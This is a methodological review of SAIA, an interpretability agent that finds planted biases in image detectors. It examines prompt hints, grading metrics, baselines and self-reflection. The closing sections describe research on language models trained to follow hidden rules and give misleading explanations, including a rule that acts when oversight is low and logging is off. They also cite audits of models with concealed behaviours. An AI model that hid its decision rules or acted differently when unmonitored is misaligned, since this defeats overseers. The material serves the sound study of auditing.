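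An agent can only learn how a teddy bear detector treats an empty classroom by showing it one, so reasoning alone can't confirm that the detector relies on classrooms. SAIA's self-evaluation runs this kind of test. Its main difference from Self-Refine is that its feedback comes from the subject model and can contradict what the agent expected. SAIA also revises its conclusion only when the scores fail to support it, which lowers the risk of making a good conclusion worse.

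A result on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, SAIA's backbone model, suggests that a little outside feedback can help. Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, asked five models to revise answers to multiple-choice questions about mathematical reasoning. Claude's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 80.7% without feedback, but rose to 87.2% when the researchers told it only whether each answer was right or wrong. Much of the benefit came from leaving correct answers alone. Claude fixed 37.2% of the wrong ones, not much better than the 33.3% expected from picking at random among the other three options. SAIA's agent gets more information than this, since it can see which pictures scored higher or lower than predicted, and it can run further experiments.

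SAIA's self-reflection instructions also attribute the agent's own conclusion to "a fellow scientist". Tao and colleagues found that language models change other models' answers more often than their own, so this wording may make SAIA more likely to abandon a failed conclusion, though Li and colleagues don't test this.

Outside feedback doesn't guarantee a good revision. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) reports that revision improved results both with and without outside sources, and did so more consistently with them. But in *Feedback Friction* (2025), models given high-quality feedback over several attempts still levelled off below the accuracy they could theoretically reach. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used programs to list every remaining error in a text, such as a wrong word count, so the quality of the feedback was not in doubt. Across 19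 models, average success within eight revisions ranged from 17.4% for Qwen3 1.7B to 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Failed runs often repeated an earlier draft word for word.

SAIA's feedback is much less exact than that. From a score of 0.41, the agent can infer that something is wrong with "educational settings", but it has to work out that the missing child is the reason. A weak backbone could get stuck there and keep proposing the same few ideas. Li and colleagues checked for repetition by measuring the average similarity between all the hypotheses SAIA produced for each test model. It was 0.073, compared with 0.094 between the written descriptions of the 130 planted dependencies, and they conclude that SAIA explores a wide range of ideas. Both numbers are surprisingly low for CLIP, the model they used to compare the texts, which usually gives even unrelated English sentences fairly high similarity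 scores. If the figures are really distances, the hypotheses were less varied than the descriptions.

### What the prompt gives away

SAIA's instructions reveal that there is a bias to find. They also describe a bias as a feature that raises the score while covering only part of the object's class, or one that lowers the score although the object is still present. This description is close to how the test models work.

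The instructions then list four kinds of bias:

- contextual, such as the setting
- demographic, such as race, gender or age
- technical, such as lighting or camera angle
- spurious, meaning any other accidental link between the object and a feature

Settings, gender and age account for 93 of the 131 models that Li and colleagues list. An agent that follows the instructions in order will therefore reach the right kind of attribute early in most runs, though it must still identify the specific setting or group. The self-reflection instructions repeat the list of attributes, so the agent sees it again whenever a conclusion fails.

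The agent also sees two sample answers, which describe a dog classifier that prefers white dogs and a surfboard classifier that prefers surfboards at a beach. White and beach are both planted attributes in the benchmark, with five detectors each, but neither sample is the correct answer for any model. The six dog detectors all rely on settings, and the two surfboard detectors rely on the gender of the person in the picture. An agent testing a surfboard detector therefore reads a plausible wrong answer before its first experiment. Both samples name a single attribute, which may encourage an agent to stop after finding one, as SAIA seems to have done on the detectors that accept either of two attributes.

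The prompt has no format for reporting that a model has no bias. Every run ends with a bias description, which would push the agent to name a bias even in an ordinary detector. The self-evaluation offers some protection, because a made-up bias shouldn't separate the two groups of pictures, but SAIA still returns its best conclusion after ten failed rounds. Running the agent at α = 0 would show how often it reports a dependency that nobody planted. A run without the list and the samples would show how much it depends on those hints.

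## Scoring the agent's answer against the planted dependency

SAIA ends each run with a one-sentence description, for example that a suit detector relies on a man wearing the suit. To grade this description, Li and colleagues measure how well it predicts the test model's scores on new pictures, and they ask a language model to compare it with the record of what they planted.

### The predictiveness score

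To calculate the predictiveness score, Li and colleagues generate ten pictures that should score high if the explanation is right and ten that should score low. The test model scores all 20. A cut-off, whose value they don't give, turns each score into "high" or "low". The predictiveness score is the share of the 20 pictures whose result matches the prediction.

This can be written as a formula. Let p be the share of the predicted-high pictures that really score high, and q the share of the predicted-low pictures that score high anyway. Then

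predictiveness score = ½ + (p − q) / 2.

A perfect explanation has p = 1 and q = 0, so it scores 100%. An explanation unrelated to the model has p equal to q on average, so it scores about 50%, however often the model gives high scores.

A model's score is rough when it is based on only 20 pictures. If an explanation is correct for 80% of pictures in the long run, its score on one set of 20 will typically be off by about nine percentage points. Averaging over 130 models shrinks this sampling error to less than one point, so the benchmark average can be fairly precise even though individual scores are not.

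Li and colleagues don't use the record of planted dependencies in this calculation, so they could compute the same score for YOLOv8, where no record exists. The drawback is that a wrong explanation can score well.

### A wrong explanation that scores 80%

In an invented example, a tie detector relies on the wearer being a man, with α = 0.9. The object detector inside it gives every tie 0.80, so a tie on a man scores 0.80 and any other tie scores 0.08. The agent concludes that the detector relies on formal wear.

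The ten predicted-high pictures show ties at weddings and in boardrooms. The prompts don't specify the wearer's gender, and the image generator draws nine men and one woman. The ten predicted-low pictures show ties in casual settings. Three are on men, and the other seven are on women, schoolgirls or a coat hanger.

| Pictures | Tie on a man (0.80) | Any other tie (0.08) | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
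| Formal wear, predicted high | 9 | 1 | 9 of 10 |
| Casual, predicted low | 3 | 7 | 7 of 10 |

The explanation scores 80%, with 16 of 20 predictions right, although formal clothing has no effect on the detector. It scores well because the image generator tends to put men in formal clothing.

A different set of pictures would expose the mistake. Suppose the researchers, who know the planted dependency, make five pictures each of men in formal wear, men in casual clothes, women in formal wear and women in casual clothes, all with ties. The explanation "formal wear" is right about the formal men and the casual women and wrong about the other ten pictures, so it scores 50%, the same as guessing, while "men" scores 100%. The explanation and the model are the same as before, but the researchers chose these pictures instead of deriving them from the agent's answer.

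SAIA's first conclusion about the suit detector, "corporate settings", was a similar mistake. SAIA caught it during self-evaluation because some corporate pictures scored low and some non-corporate ones scored high.

### How closely the grade resembles the self-evaluation

The self-evaluation compares the average scores of its two groups of pictures instead of counting correct predictions, but this makes less difference than it seems to. If the object detector gives every picture the same score d, the gap between the two averages is

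gap = α × d × (p − q).

Both measures then depend on the explanation only through p − q. In the tie example, p is 0.9 and q is 0.3, so the predictiveness score is 80% and the gap is 0.43. SAIA would accept "formal wear" if its threshold were 0.3 and reject it if the threshold were 0.5.

SAIA revises its conclusion until the gap is large enough, so its target is very close to the measure later used to grade it. A rising predictiveness score is therefore weaker evidence that SAIA has recovered the planted dependency than it would be for an agent that had never seen the test. When Li and colleagues break SAIA's progress down by type of attribute, they report the self-evaluation scores themselves, so the target and the grade are the same in that part of the results.

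Li and colleagues reduce the problem by generating new pictures for the predictiveness score, so SAIA can't benefit from having fitted its conclusion to the 20 it saw. They may also have used different image generators for the two tests, which would explain why the paper names both Flux and DALL·E 3. Changing generators removes the quirks of one program, but not a bias that both share, such as drawing men when the prompt mentions a tie.

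Li and colleagues also compare SAIA with a baseline that has a similar advantage. They run ten copies of an agent that doesn't reflect on its conclusions, and keep the explanation with the highest predictiveness score. Because the score is noisy, picking the highest raises it a lot. If all ten explanations correctly predicted 80% of pictures in the long run, the best of the ten would score about 18.5 out of 20 on average, or 93%. They don't say whether they reported the score used for selection, which would include this whole increase, or rescored the winner on new pictures, which would remove it.

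For each planted dependency, the ideal description's score provides a ceiling for the agent's score. In the tie example, "men" should score close to 100%, so a score of 80% for "formal wear" would look clearly worse. But if errors in the test model or the pictures limited the ideal description's score to 85%, "formal wear" would look nearly as good as the correct answer.

### Explanations that are too narrow

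Oversights of this kind are common in interpretability research. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested 18 measures of how well a description fits a unit inside a network, most of them taken from earlier studies. Their example is a neuron that responds only to pets, tested on pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The description "animal" is too broad, but it gets full marks on a common measure called recall, the share of the pictures activating the neuron that fit the description. Precision, another common measure, is the share of the pictures fitting the description that activate the neuron, and it gives full marks to "dog", which is too narrow.

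Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two tests. In the first, they randomly deleted half of the correct labels for a concept, which imitates a description that is too narrow. In the second, they added random labels to the correct ones until there were twice as many, which imitates a description that is too broad. To pass, a measure had to score the damaged labels lower than the correct ones in both tests for more than 90% of units. Only five of the 18 measures passed: correlation, cosine similarity, the area under the precision-recall curve, intersection over union, and F1, which combines precision and recall.

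SAIA's two measures correspond to two that failed. When the predicted-high and predicted-low groups have the same number of pictures, the predictiveness score is the measure called inverse balanced accuracy, and the gap in the self-evaluation is the mean activation difference.

| Measure | Closest SAIA equivalent | Score fell when labels were missing | Score fell when labels were added |
|---|---|---|---|
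| Inverse balanced accuracy | Predictiveness score | 64% of units | 99.5% of units |
| Mean activation difference | Self-evaluation gap | 60% of units | 99% of units |
| F1 | None | 94% of units | 99.8% of units |

So these two measures reliably penalise descriptions that are too broad, but often miss ones that are too narrow. The percentages come from units in ordinary networks and existing collections of images and text, so they don't apply directly to SAIA. Most failures involved concepts that were rare in the data. Plain accuracy failed both tests because, for a rare concept, nearly all the correct predictions are about inputs without the concept. SAIA's equal groups avoid one version of the problem with rare concepts, but Oikarinen and colleagues warn that scores based on generated inputs favour descriptions that are too narrow.

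In SAIA's benchmark, an agent could get a perfect score after finding only one of two planted attributes. One of the bench detectors accepts benches that are either wooden or on a beach. Suppose the agent reports only "wooden". The prompt writer asks for ten wooden benches, which all score high, and ten benches that aren't wooden. If these are metal benches in parks and streets, they all score low, and the incomplete answer gets 20 out of 20. Only a non-wooden bench on a beach would expose the omission, and the explanation gives the prompt writer no reason to ask for one.

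The same half-answer does badly on the detector that requires both attributes. If only two of the ten wooden benches are on a beach, the other eight score low, and the explanation gets 12 out of 20. SAIA then receives the failed pictures and has a good chance of noticing that the beach matters. This may help explain why it did much better on detectors of this kind.

Oikarinen and colleagues suggest combining generated inputs with existing data to catch descriptions that are too narrow. For the bench detector, researchers could count how many of the highest-scoring real photographs fit "wooden". Any metal benches on beaches would count against the explanation. Someone would have to label the photographs, but a language model given the images without the scores could do much of this.

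The predictiveness score is still informative. In another experiment, Oikarinen and colleagues used units with known concepts, such as the "dog" output of a classifier, and tested how consistently each measure ranked correct descriptions above incorrect ones. Perfect ranking scores 1 and random guessing scores about 0. Correlation scored highest, at 0.88, while inverse balanced accuracy scored 0.81 and mean activation difference 0.70. But most of the wrong descriptions in such a test are far from the truth, and an interpretability agent's mistakes are more likely to be near misses like "formal wear".

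### The forced choice

Li and colleagues use the answer key directly only in their other test. They give GPT-4 the description of the planted dependency and two candidate explanations, one from SAIA and one from a baseline, and ask it to choose the candidate closer in meaning to the planted dependency. They repeat each comparison ten times and report how often GPT-4 chooses SAIA's explanation. A judge that could not distinguish the candidates would choose SAIA's half the time.

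"Formal wear" would score lower than "men" here, whatever the image generator produces. Oikarinen and colleagues advise against comparing descriptions of ordinary neurons with a "correct" one, because many neurons may not have a single correct description. That objection is much weaker for a test model, because its makers chose the dependency and wrote it down.

But the forced choice can't show how often SAIA is right. Suppose the judge always prefers a correct explanation to a wrong one, and picks at random when both are correct or both are wrong. If SAIA recovers a share a of the dependencies and the baseline recovers a share b, then

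preference rate for SAIA = ½ + (a − b) / 2.

A rate of 60%, close to what Li and colleagues measured for strong dependencies, would mean that SAIA recovers the planted dependency 20 percentage points more often than the baseline. SAIA could be right 95% of the time and the baseline 75%, or SAIA could be right 30% of the time and the baseline 10%. An engineer might trust an agent that is right 95% of the time, but would have little use for one that is right 30%.

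GPT-4 also has to choose when both answers are wrong. If SAIA's answer is "formal wear" and the baseline's is "indoor lighting", SAIA may get a win without having found the dependency. The preference rate can therefore rise because SAIA's wrong answers are closer to the truth than the baseline's.

The ten repetitions show whether GPT-4 is consistent, but a consistent judge can still be wrong every time. It might favour the longer explanation or the one it reads first. Li and colleagues don't mention swapping the order of the explanations or comparing GPT-4's choices with people's.

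### What a fuller score sheet would contain

**Recovery rate.** Other researchers have graded agents' answers as right or wrong. For the FIND benchmark, Schwettmann and colleagues gave a language model the agent's description and three input-output pairs, and asked it to pick the one pair that came from the function under study. If the function returned capital cities, the pairs might be Germany/Berlin, Germany/Europe and ruby/red. Each function had ten such questions, and guessing would get a third of them right. The researchers chose the inputs themselves, so the agent's mistakes couldn't affect the test. But the questions can be easy, because a vague description may be enough to rule out the two wrong pairs.

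*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a set of 56 language models with hidden behaviours, uses the answer key more directly. An agent makes ten guesses about each model, and a language model checks whether any guess captures the planted behaviour. This gives an absolute success rate, though a generous one because the agent gets ten guesses. SAIA gives only one answer, so the equivalent test would be whether that answer names the planted attribute and gets its direction right.

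When researchers plant several attributes, they can measure recall by counting how many the agent finds. The only absolute recovery figures Li and colleagues report are for the ten detectors with two attributes. SAIA found nine of the ten attributes planted in the five detectors that require both, but only three of the ten in the five that accept either.

Li and colleagues suggest that SAIA likely failed in the second group because it stopped after the first attribute, but this fits only one of the four failures. In the other three, SAIA found neither attribute, so its more common problem, which they also mention, was failing to isolate any planted attribute.

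**Precision.** If an agent says a suit detector relies on men, dark fabric, offices and good lighting, it has found the planted attribute, but three of its four claims are not in the record. It would still get full marks if scored on recall alone. Precision is harder to measure fairly, because an unrecorded claim may still be true of the pretrained detectors inside the test model. Researchers would need to test each extra claim before counting it as an error, for example by editing only the lighting in a set of pictures.

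**Variation between runs.** Li and colleagues repeat the judge's comparison but don't describe running SAIA more than once on the same detector. A recovery rate of 50%, for example, could mean that SAIA finds the same half of the dependencies every time, or that it has an even chance with each detector on each run. In the first case, it would miss the same dependencies however often it was run. In the second, a user could run it several times and look for agreement. Sheshadri and colleagues run their agent 16 times on each model for every set of tools. Even at the maximum of about $3 per run, five runs on every SAIA test model would cost less than $2,000.

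Researchers could have people and GPT-4 grade the same few hundred comparisons to measure how often they agree. The sample should include near misses, since almost any judge can tell "men" from "indoor lighting". Researchers could also test GPT-4 on pairs with a known answer, such as a paraphrase of the planted dependency and a slightly too broad version of it, and present each pair in both orders.

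### Models with nothing planted

All these measures use models that have a planted dependency, so they don't measure how often an agent reports one that doesn't exist. Li and colleagues don't report running SAIA on versions of their detectors without a planted dependency, so its false-alarm rate is unknown.

A high false-positive rate would make the agent's reports much less useful, even if it found most real dependencies. Suppose an agent finds 80% of the dependencies that exist but also reports one in 30% of models that have none. If an engineer runs it on 100 models, ten of which have a dependency, she can expect eight correct reports and 27 false ones.

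Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested older explanation methods on models with a planted signal and on controls without one. They trained the models on hand and knee X-rays and on photographs of dogs. To plant a signal, they added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a background blur to the training pictures of one class. They then checked whether adding the signal to new pictures moved them into that class. A model counted as "spurious" if more than 85% of the pictures moved, and as "normal" if fewer than 10% did for every signal and class.

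To measure false alarms, they gave a normal and a spurious model the same pictures containing the signal and compared the explanations. If the explanations look alike, a user could wrongly conclude that the normal model relies on the signal too. Methods that highlight influential parts of a picture were prone to this error.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reaches a more optimistic conclusion about such explanations. It also compares a model trained on spurious data with one trained on clean data, and finds that the explanations contain a significant amount of information for telling the two apart, even when nobody knows the spurious signal in advance. The two results are compatible, since people may fail to use the information that explanations contain. Both measurements required a clean model for comparison.

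Controls can also show how informative a high prediction score is. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) studied Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, along with versions whose weights were replaced with random numbers. The study used sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activations into many features. A language model described each feature, then used the description to predict where the feature would be active.

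In many settings, the descriptions predicted the features of random models about as well as those of trained ones, although the gap was wider for the smallest models. The random models' features were easy to describe and predict because they tended to respond to only one or a few tokens (words or pieces of words). The descriptions could therefore be accurate without being evidence that the model had learned anything. Heap and colleagues recommend random models as a routine baseline.

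Researchers can also use an unplanted model to check the answer key. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) compares 13 AuditBench models with Qwen3-14B, an ordinary model, using criteria set in advance. On prompts meant to trigger its hidden behaviour, each model had to show the behaviour more than half the time and more often than Qwen3-14B, with the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the difference above 20 percentage points. Only seven passed. An agent that found no hidden behaviour in one of the other six might have described that model fairly accurately and still been marked wrong.

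Setting α to 0 in SAIA's benchmark would provide controls with no planted dependency. The agent would need the same instructions as before, plus the option of answering that it found no dependency. Grounding DINO could have biases of its own, so some dependencies the agent reports at α = 0 might be real, and researchers would have to check them with edited pictures.

The comparison would be most informative if made separately for each object. At α = 0, for example, the nine tie detectors all become the same model. If SAIA often reported that this model relies on men, the same report about the tie detector built to prefer men would be weak evidence that SAIA had found the planted rule.

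## Measuring what self-reflection adds

The main difference between SAIA and earlier agents is that, after reaching a conclusion, SAIA checks it on new pictures and goes back to experimenting if the scores don't fit. To measure how much this helps, Li and colleagues gave the same test models to three systems that never revise a final conclusion. They also scored an ideal description of each planted dependency, as a ceiling.

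### What each comparison rules out

| Comparison | Rounds of experiments | How it gets its answer | What SAIA rules out by doing better |
|---|---|---|---|
| MILAN-style labeller | None | Describes the highest-scoring pictures | The top pictures already give the answer away |
| MAIA-style agent | One | States its first conclusion | The tools and backbone explain the result without any revision |
| Best of ten MAIA-style agents | Ten | Keeps the explanation with the highest predictiveness score | More attempts would do just as well |
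| Ground-truth description | None | Restates the planted dependency | Nothing, since this is the ceiling |

The MAIA-style agent follows the design of Rott Shaham and colleagues but uses SAIA's tools and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as its backbone. It also revises its hypotheses while it experiments, but it lacks the final check and the extra rounds that follow a failed check.

SAIA could beat the single agent just because its extra rounds give it more computation. A ten-round SAIA run costs about $3, or roughly 30 cents a round. At that rate, a typical SAIA run of two to four rounds costs 60 cents to $1.20, while a single MAIA-style run costs at most about 30 cents.

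The best-of-ten comparison deals with this objection, because running ten agents costs about as much as SAIA's longest runs and several times as much as its usual ones. Li and colleagues also pick the best of the ten by predictiveness score, the same measure used in the comparison, which gives the agents a second advantage. This is the hardest of the three comparisons for SAIA to win.

### The rise over the rounds

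SAIA's average predictiveness score rises over the rounds at both α = 0.9 and α = 0.5. Li and colleagues describe it as approaching the ceiling set by the ideal descriptions. It ends above all three baselines at both strengths. They call the margin significant but show it in a graph without giving a number.

The scores are consistently lower at α = 0.5 than at 0.9. Part of this difference probably comes from the test, since a bus of the wrong colour that keeps half its score can still fall on the wrong side of the cut-off between "high" and "low". Even a perfect description would make some wrong predictions as a result.

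The self-evaluation scores also rise for gender, age, colour, state and setting. At α = 0.9 they level off early, but at α = 0.5 they fluctuate in the first rounds and take longer to settle. Most runs stop after two to four rounds, so any later rise in the averages comes from the minority of models that were hardest for SAIA.

A rising curve isn't enough to show that reflection helps, because an agent that learns nothing from a failed check and starts again would also produce one. If each attempt has a 40% chance of being right and the check is always correct, the share of correct answers after n rounds is 1 − 0.6ⁿ, which is 40% after one round, 64% after two, 78% after three and 99% after ten. The average run would last about two and a half rounds, much like SAIA's.

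Ten independent agents would also reach 99% under these assumptions, as long as a correct answer was always selected when there was one. SAIA's lead over the best of ten therefore suggests that the ten agents tend to make the same mistakes. They share a backbone and can all fetch the same top-scoring photographs. If "corporate settings" is the natural first guess about a suit detector, most of the ten will probably make it. SAIA sees that guess fail, which gives it a reason to try a different one.

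It is less clear which part of the process gives SAIA this advantage. After a failed check, the agent gets new pictures and scores but also runs another full round of experiments, and Li and colleagues don't test these separately. A useful control would restart the agent after each failure and tell it only which conclusions had failed. This might close some of the gap, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained about four percentage points on Tao and colleagues' mathematics questions when told only whether its answers were right.

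More rounds also make it more likely that a wrong conclusion will pass the check by luck. If each wrong conclusion has a 5% chance of passing, an agent that reaches ten in a row has about a 40% chance of accepting one of them (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

Language-model methods that search for patterns in another model's behaviour often report false ones. Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, measured the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported patterns that aren't real. It was often between 40% and 95%, including for methods that adapt their search to earlier results. SAIA was not among the methods they describe, so its rate could be quite different.

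To reduce the false discovery rate, Madras and colleagues used half of each method's queries for the search and the other half to test the resulting hypotheses on fresh outputs. They also required stronger evidence when a method was allowed to propose more hypotheses. These changes lowered the rate to around their 10% target, but the methods found 36% fewer real patterns on average. Their own method, DISCO, adjusts the standard of evidence to the number of hypotheses it actually tests, and found more real patterns with the same target.

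SAIA could use a simple version of this by repeating the self-evaluation on 20 new pictures before it accepts a conclusion. A wrong conclusion with a 5% chance of passing each check would pass both only once in 400 attempts. But the repeat wouldn't catch an error like labeling a tie detector "formal wear", which passes because the image generator keeps putting men in formal clothes.

### How often the judge preferred SAIA

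SAIA's advantage is more modest in the forced-choice test than in the predictiveness curves. When GPT-4 compared each explanation with the planted dependency at α = 0.9, it chose SAIA's in 59%, 60% and 62% of comparisons with the three baselines. The margins of error are two or three percentage points. Li and colleagues report a weaker preference at α = 0.5.

If GPT-4 always recognised a correct explanation, these rates would mean that SAIA recovered the planted dependency 18 to 24 percentage points more often than the baselines. One of those baselines never runs an experiment.

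The three rates are too close together to rank the baselines. By this measure, there is no clear sign that a MAIA-style agent's experiments bring it closer to the planted dependency than describing the top pictures would, or that picking the best of ten agents helps. The comparison is indirect, because GPT-4 compared each baseline only with SAIA.

SAIA's advantage could be larger than the forced choice suggests if GPT-4 is an unreliable judge. Suppose that, when exactly one explanation is correct, GPT-4 picks it with probability r. Then

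preference rate for SAIA = ½ + (a − b) × (r − ½),

where a and b are the shares of dependencies that SAIA and the baseline recover. With r = 0.8, a preference of 60% means a lead of 33 percentage points instead of 20.

The reported margins of error may be small because GPT-4, the judge, often split its ten votes on a pair of explanations. If it had given the same verdict all ten times on every pair, the standard error over 130 models would be about four points, which is larger than the reported margins. Another possibility is that the margins treat the ten repetitions as independent. The true standard error could then be about four points, and a preference of 59% would be only about two standard errors above chance.

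Both sets of results could also be right. Answers like "formal wear" can pass SAIA's checks, but GPT-4 would score them low, so the predictiveness score could rise faster than the rate of correct answers. Li and colleagues could test this by having GPT-4 judge after each round whether SAIA's explanation names the planted attribute.

### Two planted attributes

The ten models with two attributes give the clearest evidence that the check itself matters. On these models, Li and colleagues compared SAIA only with the MAIA-style agent.

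| Rule | Agent | Found neither attribute | Found one | Found both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both required | SAIA | 0 models | 1 | 4 |
| Both required | MAIA-style | 1 model | 4 | 0 |
| Either accepted | SAIA | 3 models | 1 | 1 |
| Either accepted | MAIA-style | 3 models | 2 | 0 |

When the detector required both attributes, the MAIA-style agent usually found one and stopped. SAIA's self-evaluation can catch such incomplete answers. For example, SAIA might answer "wooden" for the detector that requires a wooden bench on a beach. If α = 0.9, the object score is 0.80, and two of the ten wooden benches are on a beach, the average scores of the two groups differ by only 0.14, so the answer will probably fail the evaluation and SAIA will keep looking.

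When the detector accepts either attribute, the same incomplete answer gives a gap of 0.58 if two of the other benches are on a beach. If none are, the gap is 0.72, the largest a complete answer could produce. A conclusion that passes ends the run, so SAIA doesn't get another round in which it might have found the beach attribute.

A different explanation is needed for the three models in which SAIA found neither attribute, and it could be that the agent edited pictures that had both. If the agent starts with a wooden bench on a beach and replaces the wood with metal, the score stays high because of the beach. If it then restores the wood and replaces the beach with a street, the score stays high because of the wood. Each edit makes the changed attribute seem irrelevant, because the score drops only when both change at once. The problem would be worse for attributes that often appear together,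 such as flowers and a home setting in pictures of vases, because the top-scoring photographs would often contain both.

An agent could avoid both problems by testing every combination. For the bench detector, that means pictures of wooden and metal benches, each on a beach and on a street. Four pictures are enough for two candidate attributes, but ten candidates would give 1,024 combinations, so the agent has to narrow the list first. Li and colleagues suggest a tree-structured series of experiments that would make the agent look for further attributes after finding one.

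Five models of each kind are too few to estimate success rates. Four successes out of five are compatible with a true rate from about 28% to 99%, and one out of five with a rate from about 1% to 72%. The contrast with the MAIA-style agent is a little firmer for the models that require both attributes. If chance alone had decided which of the ten runs succeeded, SAIA would have had all four successes about 2% of the time. For the models that accept either attribute, one success against none could easily be luck.

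Repeated runs would also help, since *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) points out that these agents' outputs can vary substantially from run to run. But only testing more pairs of attributes could show whether the difference between the two rules holds generally.

### Reversed stereotypes

SAIA's explanations predict scores less well for the reversed demographic models, such as a tie detector that prefers women, than for those that follow a stereotype. But the explanations improve over the rounds at both values of α, so SAIA isn't just repeating its first assumptions.

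Li and colleagues think the lower scores probably come from the backbone. A language model that associates ties with men may not consider women early on, and it may interpret ambiguous results as support for that association. The check can correct this only when its pictures contradict the association. If the agent attributes low scores to office settings and never varies the wearer's gender, it could pursue the wrong kind of explanation for several rounds.

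The image generator's tendency to put ties on men is another possible cause. But when Li and colleagues varied that tendency in tests of the tie detector biased toward men, SAIA needed more rounds if the generator's bias matched the detector's.

This is the opposite of what would explain the lower scores on reversed models. When every generated tie is on a woman, the generated pictures score low while the top-scoring photographs show men, so the difference is easier to notice. Likewise, a generator that favours men should make it easier to study a detector that prefers women.

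The experiment gives some support to the backbone explanation, although it covers only one object. The generator could also lower the final scores by drawing a man when the test asks for a woman in a tie, because even a correct description would then lead to a wrong prediction. Comparing the ideal descriptions' scores for the reversed and stereotyped models would show how much of the difference comes from the pictures.

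### When the picture tool fails

Li and colleagues present SAIA's self-reflection as a way to reduce errors from its tools. Their blank-prompt test, in which SAIA noticed the fault in 80% of corrupted trials, gives only limited support for this. They count a fault as noticed whether SAIA spotted it during its first experiments or after a failed check, so a MAIA-style agent might have noticed many of the same faults. They also don't report how often SAIA went on to name the right attribute, and an agent can discard the bad images and still reach a wrong conclusion. Running both agents with the same faulty generator and grading their final answers would measure the benefit of self-reflection directly.

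SAIA also can't tell from a failed self-evaluation whether its conclusion or the pictures were wrong. Suppose it correctly concludes that a detector gives higher scores to women in ties, but the generator draws men in most of the pictures that should score high. The gap in scores between the two groups will be small, and SAIA may abandon the right answer. It can avoid this only by comparing each picture with its prompt. Its instructions to note when similar prompts lead to different scores encourage this comparison.

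### A result from one 2024 backbone

Li and colleagues published these results at NeurIPS 2025, but the agent's backbone, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, dates from 2024. As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published a rerun with a newer or open-weight backbone, or results for a later agent on the 130 models.

A newer backbone would probably improve the scores of both SAIA and the MAIA-style agent. If the newer model usually found the planted attribute in its first round, self-reflection would have fewer mistakes to correct. If it was mainly better at working out why a check had failed, the advantage of self-reflection could grow. Finding out which happens would require rerunning the test with both agents upgraded.

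Some of SAIA's problems would remain with any backbone. If a detector responds to either of two attributes and the agent identifies only one, the self-evaluation would still accept its conclusion unless the test images happened to include the other. A more capable agent might test the combinations before stating its conclusion, but the self-evaluation wouldn't require it to.

Newer evidence suggests that iteration also helps on other kinds of models. The agent in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* proposes competing explanations of a language model's internal features and tests them with targeted prompts. On the Gemma-2 models, its explanations improved on labels written in a single pass. Like the comparison between SAIA and the MILAN-style labeller, this result supports running experiments and refining explanations in general. Isolating the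 value of revising after a failed check would also require comparing the agent with a version that runs the same number of experiments but never sees the result of the check.

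## Planting decision rules in language models and closing off easier routes to the answer

Unlike a vase detector, which only returns a score, a language model can answer questions about itself, so an interpretability agent could find a planted dependency just by asking. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 language models to follow hidden yes-or-no rules and controlled what each model outputs when asked for its reasons.

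The researchers wanted to avoid a problem they call the elicitation confounder. Suppose an auditor questions a model, examines its activations with a new tool and then names its hidden rule. The model might have stated the rule to anyone who asked, so the auditor's success doesn't show that the tool helped. To measure what the tool added, researchers need a second auditor that sees the same answers from the model but has no tool. They also need some models that won't reveal the rule when questioned, since otherwise both auditors will succeed.

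### The planted trees

Each model makes one kind of decision: whether to buy a car, whether to watch a film, or whether a request to an AI system violates a safety policy. It bases the decision on ten named fields. Five have two possible values, such as black or white for a car's colour, and five are whole numbers, such as its price.

Each rule is a random decision tree of depth 1 to 4. For a tree of depth d, the researchers pick d of the ten fields and build the tree so that every path from top to bottom tests all of them, though not always in the same order. The tree has 2ᵈ − 1 tests and ends in 2ᵈ leaves, each with a yes or no answer. The tests divide the inputs roughly in half, and between 40% and 60% of inputs get a yes.

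Zhong and colleagues then fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B, a small open language model, on 100,000 examples labelled by the tree. They used LoRA, which trains small matrices added to the network and leaves the original weights unchanged. The training examples came in about 1,000 different phrasings, and the test used phrasing that wasn't among them, so a model couldn't succeed by memorising sentence patterns.

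They kept a model only if it agreed with its tree on more than 95% of 2,000 new inputs, and retrained the roughly one in ten that failed. This tests whether the model follows its intended rule more directly than any check Li and colleagues report for SAIA's detectors. The rule is also in the model's trained weights rather than in a wrapper.

### Faithful, misleading and absent explanations

One of the paper's illustrations is a policy model that answers yes when oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70. Zhong and colleagues trained models under three conditions, which differ in the text that follows the answer:

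- **Faithful:** the training examples give the real reason, so the model learns to continue "yes, because" with low oversight, disabled logging and high risk.
- **Misleading:** the answers are still correct, but the reasons come from a second tree that shares no fields with the real one. The model might cite an unauthorised user, a complex request and a low trust score.
- **Absent:** the training examples contain only yes or no.

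There are 20 models for each combination of condition, depth and type of decision, which gives the total of 720.

To get an explanation, the researchers add "because" to the end of the model's answer and let the model continue for ten tokens. Ten tokens are too few for three full conditions like those in the policy example, so the test probably understates how much a faithful model's explanations would reveal under longer questioning.

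The absent condition may not fully block this route either. Zhong and colleagues describe the text these models produce after "because" as mostly empty or made up. Agents that read it still predicted the models' answers slightly better than agents that didn't, but the difference was small enough that it could be due to chance.

### How much a tool can add

Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on what a tool can contribute. Let D be the examples the auditor has seen, V the model's explanation and W the tool's output. X is a new input and Y is the model's answer to it. Acc\* is the accuracy of the best possible predictor with the information in brackets, which always includes X as well. Then

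0 ≤ Acc\*(D, V, W) − Acc\*(D, V) ≤ √(½ × I(Y; W | D, V, X)).

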